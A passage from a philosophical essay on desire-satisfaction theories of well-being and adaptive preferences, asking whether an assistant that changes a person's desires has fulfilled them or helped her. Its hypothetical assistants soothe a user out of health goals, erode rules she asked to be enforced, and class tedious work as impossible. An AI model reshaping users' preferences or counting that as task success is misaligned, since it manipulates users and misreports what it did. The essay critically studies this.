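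Rabinowicz borrows an analogy from the philosopher Krister Bykvist. An umbrella is one metre long. If people had adopted a longer standard for the metre, they would have called the umbrella shorter than a metre, but its length would have been the same. In the same way, actual preferences fix what is valuable, and imagining different preferences doesn't change it. So an assistant can't turn Nora's Sunday alone into the visit she wanted by changing her preferences about Sundays.

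On the satisfaction reading, an assistant measures success by the share of current desires that are met, so realising, extinguishing and replacing desires score equally. On the object reading, it holds Nora's present desires fixed and measures success by how many of the things she originally wanted she gets, and only realising her desires gets her all three. In Zinke's starker example, Ben is starving, and a theory based only on the amount of satisfaction gives no objection in principle to making him want to die instead of giving him food.

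The same ambiguity appears in the phrase "what she prefers". If Nora asks for soup at noon but would rather have fish by six, "cook what she prefers" may mean the soup she preferred when she asked, or whatever she prefers when dinner is served. Philosophers call the first reading *de re*, about a particular thing, and the second *de dicto*, about whatever fits the description. Stuart Russell's first principle for AI, to maximise "the realization of human preferences", has both readings. It could mean bringing about what people want when the machine starts work, or what they want when it has finished.

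A good cook would normally serve Nora the fish. Insisting on the soup because she wanted it at noon would be obtuse, and this is the problem with fixing her preferences at one moment. In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) discusses a case in which Elon wants humans to colonise Mars but no longer wants this when they do. The object reading seems to imply that the colony is still good for him. Requiring the desire and its object to exist at the same time avoids this, and Van Weelden thinks either reading can include that requirement. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) argue that the object reading isn't a form of utilitarianism, since the rainforest would keep its value even if its survival satisfied nobody. This seems right as a criticism of a theory of welfare, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a helper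 did what it was asked to do.

The object reading also doesn't distinguish the two routes unless we specify whose preferences count. van Roojen (1996) describes a version in which the things a person desires themselves make up her good. He thinks it natural, on this version, that if people were disposed to want different things, those things would be their good. An assistant that made Nora want a Sunday alone would then have made something she already had good for her. Van Weelden points out that the two readings may agree about how well off a person is and disagree only about which things are good for her and why.

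Rabinowicz's view is also hard to apply to an assistant, because Rabinowicz was comparing the actual world with imagined ones, whereas an assistant chooses which of several futures becomes actual. The preferences of the Nora who likes Sundays alone don't count before the assistant acts, because she is hypothetical, but they do count afterwards, because she is then the only Nora there is. Rabinowicz allows that one can describe values relative to one set of preferences or another, but that doesn't tell the assistant which set to use.

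Direction of fit gives some support to starting from the desires a person has now. Someone who wants something normally cares about the thing itself, and only secondarily, if at all, about having a satisfied desire. In Rabinowicz's example, a person wants to understand the theory of relativity out of curiosity. She could not care at all that understanding it would also satisfy a desire of hers. If somebody took away her curiosity, she would be no closer to understanding the theory.

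Helpers are more likely than the person herself to lose sight of this. Van Weelden cites Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who observe that someone acting on her own desire need only think about what makes its object attractive, while anyone else who wants to take account of it has to think about the desire itself. An assistant that is thinking about Nora's desire for tea, rather than about tea, could easily start treating the desire as the thing to be dealt with.

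### When the desire is about oneself

Zinke admits in a footnote that preferences are part of the world too, so "changing the world" and "changing the person" aren't strictly opposites. This matters most when people want something about themselves to change. A woman who wants to like opera wants it to be true that she likes opera, and only a change in her tastes will make it true. Here p is a fact about her, so under the first premise the helper must change her, and the third premise is false of any method that works.

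A smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes has two relevant desires, the craving and the wish to be rid of it. A successful treatment removes the craving and so fulfils the wish. Giving her a cigarette satisfies the craving, at least for an hour, but doesn't fulfil the wish. Each option therefore satisfies one of her two original desires, so direction of fit gives us no reason to prefer the treatment to the cigarette. We can still use it to identify which one she is asking for when she tells a doctor she wants to quit.

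Desires about oneself can also specify how the change should happen. Sobel and Copp note that people often want an outcome because somebody has earned it. The woman who wants to like opera may want to do so by learning to follow the music, in which case a pill that made her like it would not satisfy her desire. If she hasn't thought about how she wants to change, it is unclear whether the pill would give her what she wanted.

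Most people would also like to be content, and an assistant could use this as a pretext for removing every desire that was hard to meet. It could correctly claim to be realising Nora's wish for contentment, but it would still have failed with the bicycle and the visit. The argument is therefore safe to apply only to one desire at a time. How much the wish for contentment should weigh against the others depends on Nora's priorities, not on direction of fit.

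Zinke considers the objection that people may also want others not to change their desires. Ann, a teenager, wants to be a pop star and wants nobody to change that desire, so changing it would frustrate her second desire. Zinke replies that one should change the second desire first. Once Ann no longer minds, changing the first frustrates nothing. On the satisfaction reading, this reply is hard to fault. On the object reading, with Ann's present desires held fixed, the order makes no difference, because she wanted nobody to interfere at the start and somebody has. The reply also has trouble with a desire that nobody interfere with *this very desire*, since there is no higher desire to remove first. Zinke accepts this, but suggests that satisfying all of Ann's other preferences might make up for it.

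### Desires that ought to go

The second premise is easy to overstate. Being unmet doesn't make a desire faulty, but the desire may still be foolish or wicked, as Law's example of revenge shows. Kanwal and Tran justify intervening on the preference to smoke on the grounds that addiction, misinformation and exposure helped form it.

Zinke goes further and argues that changing a desire can be the right response to the mismatch itself. Ann's voice is terrible, and no singing lessons will help. Her parents might do best to interest her in painting or sport until she forgets about pop music, or perhaps to introduce her to punk. Later, Ann is planning her honeymoon. She wants to go to the mountains and her fiancé Ben wants to go to the sea, but they can afford only one trip and definitely want to take it together. A friend they consult can't give them both what they want unless one of their desires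 changes.

These are good reasons to think that influence on desires is sometimes welcome, but they don't show that Ann's desire to be a pop star was satisfied. If she takes up painting and is happy, her parents have done well by her without making her a pop star. Their task was only to look after Ann, not to satisfy that particular desire, so the argument's conclusion doesn't apply to them.

Zinke suggests the rule that we satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible, for instance because they are unrealistic or conflict with each other. This rule handles the cases of Ann's singing and the honeymoon, and it keeps people out of the preference adjustment machine. For an AI system, much would depend on who decides what is impossible. An assistant that found the bicycle repair tedious would have a motive to class it as impossible, like Ann's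 singing career. Zinke also doubts that a theory concerned only with the amount of satisfaction can justify the rule, since the natural reasons for it appeal to autonomy, or to people shaping their own preferences.

### Whose desire it is

Even when a person could reasonably change her own desire, it may not be reasonable for a helper to change it. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes a puzzle about changing one's own desires in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018). If well-being comes from satisfied preferences, then prudence, or what people have reason to do for their own good, seems to be neutral between getting what one prefers and changing one's preferences to suit what one already has.

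Dorsey argues against that neutrality with the case of Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the last test to become one or take a pill that will make her permanently prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, disagrees, because after the pill she would value being a pilot as much as she would otherwise have valued being an astronaut. If she will be equally well off either way, neither choice is more prudent.

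Dorsey replies that an act can't supply its own justification. Faith will prefer to stay a pilot only if she takes the pill, so that preference can't be a reason to take it. Heathwood answers with the example of Riesen, who has to paint his house white or grey. He now prefers white, but would come to prefer grey if he thought about it a little longer, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. On Dorsey's principle, Riesen's later preference for grey can't count in favour of thinking longer, so he should choose white at once. That seems wrong, since it hardly matters what he does.

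Riesen's case is a good objection to Dorsey's principle as a rule for one's own deliberation, but it doesn't show that the principle is a bad one for helpers. Suppose Faith asks a colleague to help her through the tests and he puts the pill in her coffee. Heathwood's reasoning implies that she will be as well off as if she had flown. But the colleague still hasn't helped her through the tests, and the fact that she no longer wants to take them is a poor excuse, because he caused that change. Cases between the colleague's and Riesen's are harder to judge. An assistant that tells Riesen to sleep on it also causes him to prefer grey, yet most people would call that good advice.

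Riesen is like the shopper who wrote his own list, and the colleague is like the shopper carrying his wife's list. The norm that comes with a desire applies to the person who has it. On Gregory's account, for example, Nora's desire for tea gives her a reason to make some, but it doesn't follow that a stranger has a reason to make it for her. Her assistant has a reason because it took on the job. Direction of fit determines what would count as doing that job, but the duty to do it comes from the assistant's arrangement with Nora.

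### A test of whether the task was done

Within those limits the argument is sound, and it gives us a usable test. Before starting, the helper should write down what the person asked for, and check afterwards whether it came about. An assistant can't pass this test by making Nora indifferent to her bicycle. If someone no longer wants what she asked for, the record should show that the desire lapsed, and perhaps why, but not that the helper satisfied it.

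An assistant can fail the test without doing anything wrong. Suppose the shop has no butter, and the assistant truthfully mentions that margarine is cheaper and keeps longer. The woman thinks it over and decides she would rather have margarine. She doesn't get butter, but she has withdrawn the request and has nothing to complain about. An assistant can also do wrong while passing the test, for example by stealing the butter from a neighbour's fridge.

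Alice's two stories also show that the test falls short of a moral rule. Both assistants fail it, because the first soothed the sick Alice instead of helping her to be healthier, and the second gradually led the anxious Alice to give up the rules she had asked it to enforce. Anyone who thinks the first assistant wronged Alice and the second did her good needs a reason other than the test.

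## Whether new desires that are met make a person better off

One possible reason for judging Alice's two assistants differently is that the first left her worse off and the second better off. Whether that is true depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorts the answers into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

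An AI that makes people want things and then supplies those things is mainly a problem for the desire theories, because on the simplest of them it would be doing people a great deal of good. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, sets out that simplest version. It is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to, and stronger desires count for more in both directions. One way to value a whole life is to add everything up:

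well-being = total strength of met desires − total strength of unmet desires

One way to judge whether new desires that are met make a person better off is to add up the satisfaction in the person's life. Another is to ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. The two methods can give different results, since a person may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction.

Much of the theory's appeal comes from the idea that something can't benefit a person if it doesn't appeal to her. Heathwood quotes Peter Railton's version, that what is good for a person must be something she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if she were rational and aware. An AI that plants desires can meet this requirement, because the person then does find the thing attractive.

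### Parfit's addiction case

Parfit imagines telling someone who accepts the summing theory that he is about to improve her life. He will inject her with an addictive drug, and from then on she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire itself is neither pleasant nor painful, and the same is true of the injections and their after-effects. The desire would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour, but he gives her ample supplies, so she never has to. She spends the rest of each day as she does now.

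She would probably turn the offer down, and if he injected her anyway she would always regret it. But her regret might be mild. She may dislike the idea of being addicted to anything, and she has to remember to carry the drug with her, but her morning craving is much stronger than her regret.

If her wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3, each morning's craving has a strength of 10, and both count once a day, then she scores 3 a day without the drug. With it, she loses 3 for the unwanted addiction and gains 10 for the injection, a net 7. Over a year, the drug raises her total from 1,095 to 2,555. Parfit finds it implausible that she is any better off.

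The obvious fix is to ignore desires that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it implies that agony could not be bad for the person in it. Someone in agony strongly desires not to be in that state, but she would prefer not to have this desire, since the state would not be painful if she did not mind it. The revised theory would therefore ignore her desire. Heathwood adds that if only the desires people want to have could contribute to well-being, nothing could benefit animals or people who never reflect on their desires.

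Parfit answers by counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The woman prefers not to become an addict, and later prefers to stop being one. Her separate morning cravings don't count, because she already took them into account when forming those preferences. Counted this way, the drug takes her from 3 to −3.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that Parfit's case is possible. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it and still wants it while it happens, yet is supposed to feel no pleasure. But Parfit himself thinks that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injection is pleasant, Parfit has done much the same as a friend who introduces her to coffee, and her dislike of the habit resembles the aversion to innocent pleasures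 that a severe religious upbringing can leave. Heathwood also finds the idea of a global desire obscure, since the addict could consider each morning's injection as a whole too.

A desire theorist can answer the case differently if the injection really holds no appeal for her. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If only attraction counts towards well-being, she gains nothing from satisfying a craving that merely drives her to the syringe. If the injection does attract her, the case is like coffee.

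This is a good reply to Parfit, but it doesn't help much with AI. A system that could create a craving might also be able to create a real attraction. Alice enjoyed her burgers; her assistant didn't leave her compulsively eating food that held no appeal for her.

### Changing the global preference too

Parfit's answer depends on the woman disliking her addiction. He describes the general pattern as one in which a person would globally prefer the life with less local satisfaction "whichever way his actual life went". An AI could break that condition by also making her prefer an addicted life, with the same strength of 3 that her aversion used to have. Her daily scores would then be:

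| What counts | No drug | Drug | Drug and a new preference for the addicted life |
|---|---|---|---|
| All desires, summed | +3 | +7 | +13 |
| Global preferences only | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Unmet desires only | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The second row shows that, on a theory of global preferences, the third life is just as good as the first. If the AI gave the new preference a strength of 8, the third life would be better. Parfit's discussion of another example supports this result. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he will be glad of whichever he chooses. He concludes that the play gives him the better evening if he would be very glad about it but only mildly glad about the party. By the same reasoning, an AI could make the addicted life the better one by making her glad enough about it.

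Heathwood's Brand-New Life is an extreme case of this. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You would not be allowed to return to your old life. But you would get a "complacency pill", which gradually makes you want the new life and stops you missing the old one. Far more of your desires would be satisfied than if you stayed. Heathwood wouldn't contemplate accepting, and suspects that very few people would, but concludes that you would be better off if you did.

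The conclusion follows from judging each life by the desires a person has while living it, an approach that the philosopher Eden Lin calls Same World Subjectivism. The alternative, Actual World Subjectivism, is to judge every possible life by the desires she actually has, so the Brand-New Life counts as bad for her while she has her old desires. However, harmless changes also count as bad on this approach. Suppose a person has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if she tried it. By her actual desires, she is better off with her usual food, which barely excites her. Another problem is that the Brand-New Life counts as good for a person once she accepts it, because her new desires are then her actual ones.

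One could stop the reversal by fixing the standard at the moment before anyone changes her. That would permanently condemn the billionaire's offer, but it would also count against the new cuisine and against an education that gave a student interests she didn't have when she enrolled.

When the new desires are as strong as the old ones and are met equally well, the simple theory implies that the person is equally well off with either set. Dorsey illustrated this puzzle with Faith, the pilot. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu calls it the problem of prudential neutrality.

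### Fehige on created desires, and the case for wanting less

Fehige holds that having a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference, so giving a person a new desire and satisfying it does not make them better off. In Fehige's best-known example, somebody paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. Kate now has a satisfied preference, but it is hard to see what good this does her. Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, quotes Fehige's conclusion: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On Fehige's view, what matters is that people don't have frustrated preferences.

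Peter Singer once described a similar idea as a moral ledger, in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying it "merely cancels out" the debit. In Parfit's case, each morning's craving subtracts 10 and each injection adds 10 back, so years of injections make no net difference to the woman, apart from her unmet wish not to be an addict. Because of that wish, the drug makes her worse off on Fehige's view, as the third row of the table shows.

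In *Absent Desires*, Handfield (2011) proposes instead that having a satisfied desire and not having the desire at all are incommensurate, other things being equal: neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal in value either. If they were equal, a small extra benefit from planting a desire, such as a free cup of coffee, would make planting it the better choice. It would not necessarily do so if they are incommensurate.

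Fehige's view gives an AI a reason to remove desires but no reason to create them. As before, repairing Nora's bicycle and making her stop wanting the repair are equally good on this view, and if repair is impossible, the AI should do the second.

Many people have recommended something like this for themselves. The Stoic Epictetus advised people to wish for events to happen as they do happen. Ajantaival cites the scholar Daniel Breyer, who reads the Pāli Buddhist tradition as holding that well-being consists in the ending of *dukkha*, or suffering and dissatisfaction, and that other things are good for us only to the extent that they help to end it. On tranquilism, a recent view Lukas Gloor based on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas, well-being depends on freedom from cravings to change one's present experience. Flow, meditative calm and dreamless sleep all count as equally free of anything bad.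 On such views, a summing theory is wrong to count satisfying a desire as a benefit when the person would have been as well off without the desire.

These traditions give less support than they seem to for an AI that weakens people's attachments. Someone who meditates to weaken her attachments usually wants to do so, and she does the work herself. An assistant that weakens someone's attachments unasked may frustrate that person's wish to keep them. On Fehige's view, this frustration is bad for the person while it lasts, although the assistant could prevent it by removing the wish first, as Zinke proposed doing with Ann's.

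Fehige also differs from the tranquilists on what it takes to remove a preference. On tranquilism, a person who feels no craving has no problem. For Fehige, people can have preferences they aren't aware of, and what counts is the attitude they would have towards something "if they fully represented it". After months of soothing, Alice doesn't worry about her diet, so tranquilism implies she is doing well. But if she would mind heart disease very much once she pictured it completely and vividly, then on Fehige's view she may still have an unmet preference for good health, which her assistant has only hidden. To remove that preference, the assistant would have to make her indifferent to heart disease even when she pictured it that way.

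### Whether past, present or later desires count

The last column of the table leaves out the woman's original wish not to become an addict, which she held until the AI changed it. Heathwood quotes Richard Brandt, who thought the "fundamental difficulty" for the desire theory was that desires change over time. In Heathwood's example, someone wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. It seems to be in his interest not to jump, no matter how long he had wanted to.

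R. M. Hare concluded that only "now-for-now and then-for-then" preferences count, meaning desires for what happens at the time of the desire. Heathwood has defended a similar requirement that the desire and its object exist at the same time. If that is right, and by Saturday an assistant has removed Nora's wish for her brother to visit, his absence on Sunday does not make her worse off.

In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Bruckner argues against this restriction. If a man desires fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, when he no longer cares about it, Bruckner thinks that satisfying his past desire still affects his well-being. Others find this counterintuitive, and Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* cites Bykvist as one of them. If Bruckner is right, and past frustrations count as well, Nora has lost something. Dorsey suggests that benefits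 from past desires belong to the time when the person had the desire, so Nora's loss would fall in the week when she was looking forward to Sunday.

A compromise is to ignore a past desire only if it was conditional on the person still having it. Most people who want to skydive at forty don't want to do it if they have come to dread it by then. By contrast, people's wishes about their own remains don't depend on still having those wishes after they die. Alice's request that her assistant refuse her later pleas for fast food is also unconditional. She made it because she expected to change her mind, so changing it is no reason to ignore the request. The same is true of the anxious Alice, whose rules about food were also meant to bind her later. On this theory both women lose something, but the anxious one can still be better off overall because she gets back her meals and her friends.

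If the man who stayed on the ground regrets it for years, perhaps he should have forced himself to jump. Heathwood thinks this may point to a surprising asymmetry, in which desires about the present and the past count but desires about the future don't. This would be especially worrying in the case of AI, because Alice's earlier hopes for her future health would count for nothing, while her later approval of what the assistant had done would count in its favour.

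Mariqueo-Russell proposes that a desire's weight should depend on both its average strength and how long the person has held it. If a desire instead counted according to its strength at the moment it is met, a driver in a rage would gain more from shouting at another motorist than from finishing a book he has moderately wanted to write for years. The proposal would discount a whim that an app arouses and satisfies within ten minutes, but it would give much more weight to a planted desire that lasted for decades. It is unclear how it would treat Parfit's addict, who might have thousands of brief desires or a single very long one.

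### Paul and Pettigrew on choices that change one's values

People often face this problem without any outside interference. L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values, as becoming a parent can. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew asks which values should guide a decision about such an experience. A person's current values might favour remaining child-free, while the values they would have as a parent might favour adopting a child. Pettigrew proposes treating oneself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choosing by a weighted average of what they value.

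Consider a simple version with two selves. If an assistant leaves Nora as she is, both her present and later selves rate her life at 6. If it reshapes her, her present self rates the resulting life at 1 and her later self rates it at 10. With a weight of w on the present self, reshaping scores

1 × w + 10 × (1 − w) = 10 − 9w

This is more than 6 whenever w is below 4/9. If the two selves count equally, reshaping scores only 5.5, but that rises to 6.5 if the assistant can raise her later rating from 10 to 12. So giving weight to the present self makes reshaping harder to justify, but the assistant can still justify it by making her later self enthusiastic enough.

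Pettigrew was writing about people who make such choices for themselves. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a further difficulty for cases where someone else steers the choice through nudges, or gentle ways of influencing decisions. As Pettigrew reports it, a person nudged into a transformative experience will judge the nudge legitimate afterwards, but only because it changed her values. If her later ratings counted in full, the assistant would get credit for approval that it manufactured. Ignoring them would be too strict, because the love new parents have for their children would not count either.

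### Which theories can call reshaping a harm

A theory can count reshaping as harmful only if its standard for judging the result is unaffected by the reshaping. Objective list theories meet this condition most directly. Parfit includes being deceived, being manipulated and losing one's liberty among the things that might be bad for people whatever they want. If manipulation belongs on the list, it is bad for Alice even though she is content. She may still gain on balance if it leads her to goods on the list, such as knowledge. A defender of this view also has to define manipulation in a way that doesn't include a teacher giving a student a love of history.

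Desire theories that count past desires can also imply that the person was harmed, but only if she had an unconditional desire that the AI ignored. Under Parfit's Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, deception is bad for a person "if and because" she doesn't want it. If an AI removed her objection to being deceived, and her past objection no longer counted, deceiving her would not harm her on this theory.

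Parfit also describes a hybrid theory, on which what is good for people is having things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. This theory seems to me wrong about few of the cases here.

On this theory, Kate gains nothing from the red tree because a tree's colour isn't worth wanting, but a student who comes to love history gains a lot, no matter who gave her the interest. The theory treats most planted desires as pointless rather than harmful, and it implies that Alice gains little even though she is content.

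The summing theory has the most trouble, since it counts planting a desire and then satisfying it as a benefit. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood argues that "artificially aroused" desires are either not defective at all or defective only in ways the theory can accommodate. For example, satisfying a desire can have bad effects. Heathwood describes a man who craves cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Eating the pie is good in itself for him but bad overall, because the illness will frustrate many of his other desires. Similarly, if Alice's diet makes her too ill to travel or play with her grandchildren, the summing theory can count those losses against the assistant. It can't do so if the assistant then makes her stop wanting to travel or play.

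On Fehige's view, giving a person a new desire is never a benefit, and it is a harm when the desire goes unmet or the person minds having it. But the view gives no reason to object to an assistant that removes a desire completely and leaves no frustration.

Even if changing someone's desires makes her better off, she may reasonably refuse the change. Heathwood would turn down the Brand-New Life despite believing it would be better, and doesn't think this refusal is irrational, because a theory of what is good for people doesn't by itself determine what they have reason to choose. An assistant that secretly gave Heathwood the complacency pill could therefore be right that the pill was beneficial and still have overridden a reasonable decision.

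## Preferences that adapt to what is available

People also lose desires without anyone's help, often because they can't have what they want. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) took the fox as the model for adaptive preferences, which have shifted to suit the options a person has or believes she has.

Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. In the book's title chapter, he says such a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he won't get any, so his preferences are a poor justification for keeping the grapes from him.

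In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton presents the problem almost as a question about direction of fit. He allows that changing the desire may sometimes be as good as changing the world, but reports two objections from Elster. The first is that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use the theory to decide what to do. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them.

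Holton also notices that the fable doesn't quite fit. A fox who calls sweet grapes sour has a false belief, which one taste would correct. If he had instead stopped wanting grapes, without making any mistake about them, nothing about the grapes would show that he was wrong. Any fault in his new preference would have to lie in something other than a mistake about the grapes.

### Elster on how preferences adapt

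Elster faults adaptive preferences for how they form. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, quotes him describing their formation as a "purely causal process" that goes on "behind the back" of the person. The person's belief that an option is out of reach lowers her opinion of that option without her choosing or noticing the change.

In character planning, by contrast, a person knows her limits and deliberately cultivates wants she can fulfil, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. Elster adds that the unconscious process tends to change wants more than necessary, and usually works by devaluing what is out of reach, whereas a planner can fit her wants to her possibilities, usually by learning to value what she has.

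Learning differs from both. A fox who had eaten the grapes and found them sour would still avoid them if they came within reach, but a fox who had merely adapted would probably want them again. Precommitment is the reverse of adaptation, because the person's preferences shape their options. Ulysses, for example, ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Alice's request that her assistant refuse her later pleas for fast food was also a precommitment.

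Elster thinks adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but he never defines autonomy. He treats it as a "mere residual", whatever is left after removing the desires that faulty mechanisms have shaped. Colburn objects that this is circular, since we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why those mechanisms are faulty.

Elster does offer two partial signs of autonomy. One is freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something, and knows that she is free to do it and free not to, then necessity hasn't shaped her want. The other concerns rankings. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are two sets of available options, and P₁ and P₂ stand for "she prefers" when each set is available. Then there should be no x and y for which

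x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A fox fails this test if he prefers grapes to blackberries when he can reach both, but blackberries to grapes when the grapes are too high. He would pass if he only became indifferent between them.

Colburn looks for a better account of what separates adaptation from character planning. Both have causes, so that can't be the difference. Nor can the difference be that adaptation is unconscious, since people seldom become hungry or sleepy by conscious effort, and that doesn't make their desires for food and sleep any worse. Elster also suggests that "drives" shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, shape planned ones. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to have only obedient desires. That meta-preference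 may itself have adapted to a society with few openings for an independent woman.

Colburn's own answer is covert influence. A preference is covertly influenced when whatever explains it would no longer do so if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. A viewer who finds out may think of other reasons to want it, or may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a preference she sincerely holds. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he realises he believes it only because he can't reach them. By contrast, a man who takes up gardening after a knee injury can know exactly why he did so and enjoy it as much as before.

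### What Sen, Nussbaum and Khader used the idea for

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, rather than by how satisfied they feel. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that writers in this tradition use "adaptation" more broadly than Elster does. They worry about deprived people who get used to their circumstances and report more well-being than those circumstances warrant.

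Law's example of Indian women's health came from Sen, whose best-known figures concern Indian widows and widowers in 1944, just after the Bengal famine. Begon (2015) reports in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that only 2.5 percent of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. If a government allocated health care by people's complaints, the widowers would get most of it.

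People draw broader conclusions from these figures than they support. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) identifies the 1944 public health survey as a study of Singur, in Bengal, which Lal and Seal published in 1949. The survey therefore can't establish how women and men across India rated their health. The answers are also beliefs rather than preferences, so a doctor could correct a malnourished widow who says she is well.

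Sen later found a similar pattern between places. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of the Indian states but also the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with poor schools and clinics, reports very little illness. Americans report the same diseases at even higher rates than Keralans. Sen attributes this pattern to better education and medical care, which help people notice what is wrong with them.

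Comparisons between individuals have mostly found that disadvantaged people report more illness. Srinivasan and colleagues found this among Indians of lower social and economic status, using a national survey from 2014. They cite an earlier analysis in which people with no formal education had about one and a half times the odds of reporting an illness. These findings weaken any general claim that disadvantaged people don't complain, but they don't show that disadvantaged people notice all their illnesses. If 60 of 100 poor people are ill and only 30 of them notice, the group will still report more illness than 100 rich people of whom 20 are ill and all 20 notice.

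Nussbaum thinks Elster was wrong to look for the fault in the process. Adults who have given up their childhood hopes of becoming opera singers or basketball stars have adapted to reality, often unconsciously and often for the better. Begon reports Nussbaum's example of an Indian organisation of self-employed women that made videos to show women more of their options. We approve of the videos because they encourage self-respect and economic independence. If they had taught women to stay indoors or accept beatings, we wouldn't call the new preferences an improvement, however much reflection had gone into them. Nussbaum thinks a change of preference is a problem only if it leads someone to prefer what she should not.

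Serene Khader, who writes on feminism and development, considers both a preference's content and how it formed, but puts the content first. She counts a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that don't favour flourishing, and if the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and living in better conditions. The preference can form consciously or unconsciously, so a woman who knowingly eats last and least, and has come to prefer it, may have an adaptive preference. A man who unconsciously loses interest in opera does not, because basic flourishing doesn't require an interest in opera.

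People can fit the definition and still be rational. As Begon reports, Khader points out that the widows may have responded sensibly to circumstances that were unlikely to change. A mother may prefer to feed her children because she cares about them more than herself, or because they will look after her later.

Begon therefore separates two meanings of "adaptive". A preference may be a bad guide to a person's own interests or to what she is entitled to. The mother's preference may serve her interests as well as anything could, given her options, but a government still shouldn't treat it as a reason to send her household less food.

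### Defenders and doubters

If content determines which preferences are adaptive, somebody has to decide which content is bad. Begon notes that Nussbaum's method risks being circular. Nussbaum draws up a list of central goods by consulting people with reliable preferences, but she counts people's preferences as reliable only if they value the goods on the list.

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes on disability, thinks the capability approach wrongly discounts what disabled people say about their own lives. In her view, the approach treats physical disability as the lack of a basic good such as bodily health, so it must rank a disabled life below an otherwise similar life without the disability. If a disabled woman says that she likes her life and wouldn't change it, defenders of the approach can say that she has adapted, and so dismiss the best evidence that the ranking is wrong.

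Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with earlier prejudices. Most people now think it common sense that being disabled is worse than not being disabled. In the 1950s most people thought the same about being gay rather than straight, and Europeans in the 1200s probably thought the same about being female rather than male. A gay man in 1955 who said he was happy as he was could have been told that he was making the best of it. That reply would have expressed the speaker's prior opinion of his life without adding any evidence about it.

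Begon accepts much, but not all, of this. On Begon's distinction, a policy can refuse to base everyone's entitlements on one person's contentment without implying that she is deceived about her own life. This answers the charge that the policy insults her, but leaves open who chooses the entitlements.

Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences in general. Ordinary preferences give people some reason to act on them, though other reasons can defeat it. Since preferences respond to past choices and circumstances all the time, Bruckner presumes that an adaptive one is rational unless something specific counts against it. On his view, a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never reflects. The fox would probably fail this test, because he would see that height doesn't make grapes sour. But it is hard to say how much reflection to require. People can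 reflect and still endorse an inconsistent ranking, while nobody could have full information about every alternative. Friedman's obedient wife might also endorse her obedience every time she reflected on it.

Dorsey goes further and calls adaptation a red herring. He takes no position on whether the standard examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. Two girls, for example, might not want to learn to read. One lost interest because her village has no school, and the other was never interested, although there is a good school across the road. If illiteracy is bad for the first girl, it is also bad for the second, who hasn't adapted to anything. And the retired opera hopeful has adapted without any harm. So adaptation seems neither necessary nor sufficient to make a preference troubling.

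This comparison is a good argument against the view that adaptation is itself the fault, but adaptation could still be a useful sign that something else is wrong. In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, Eftekhari also replies to Dorsey, arguing that some adaptive preferences involve an error in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. A man who couldn't get an interesting job might say he still wants interesting work, without mentioning that he now calls any steady work interesting.

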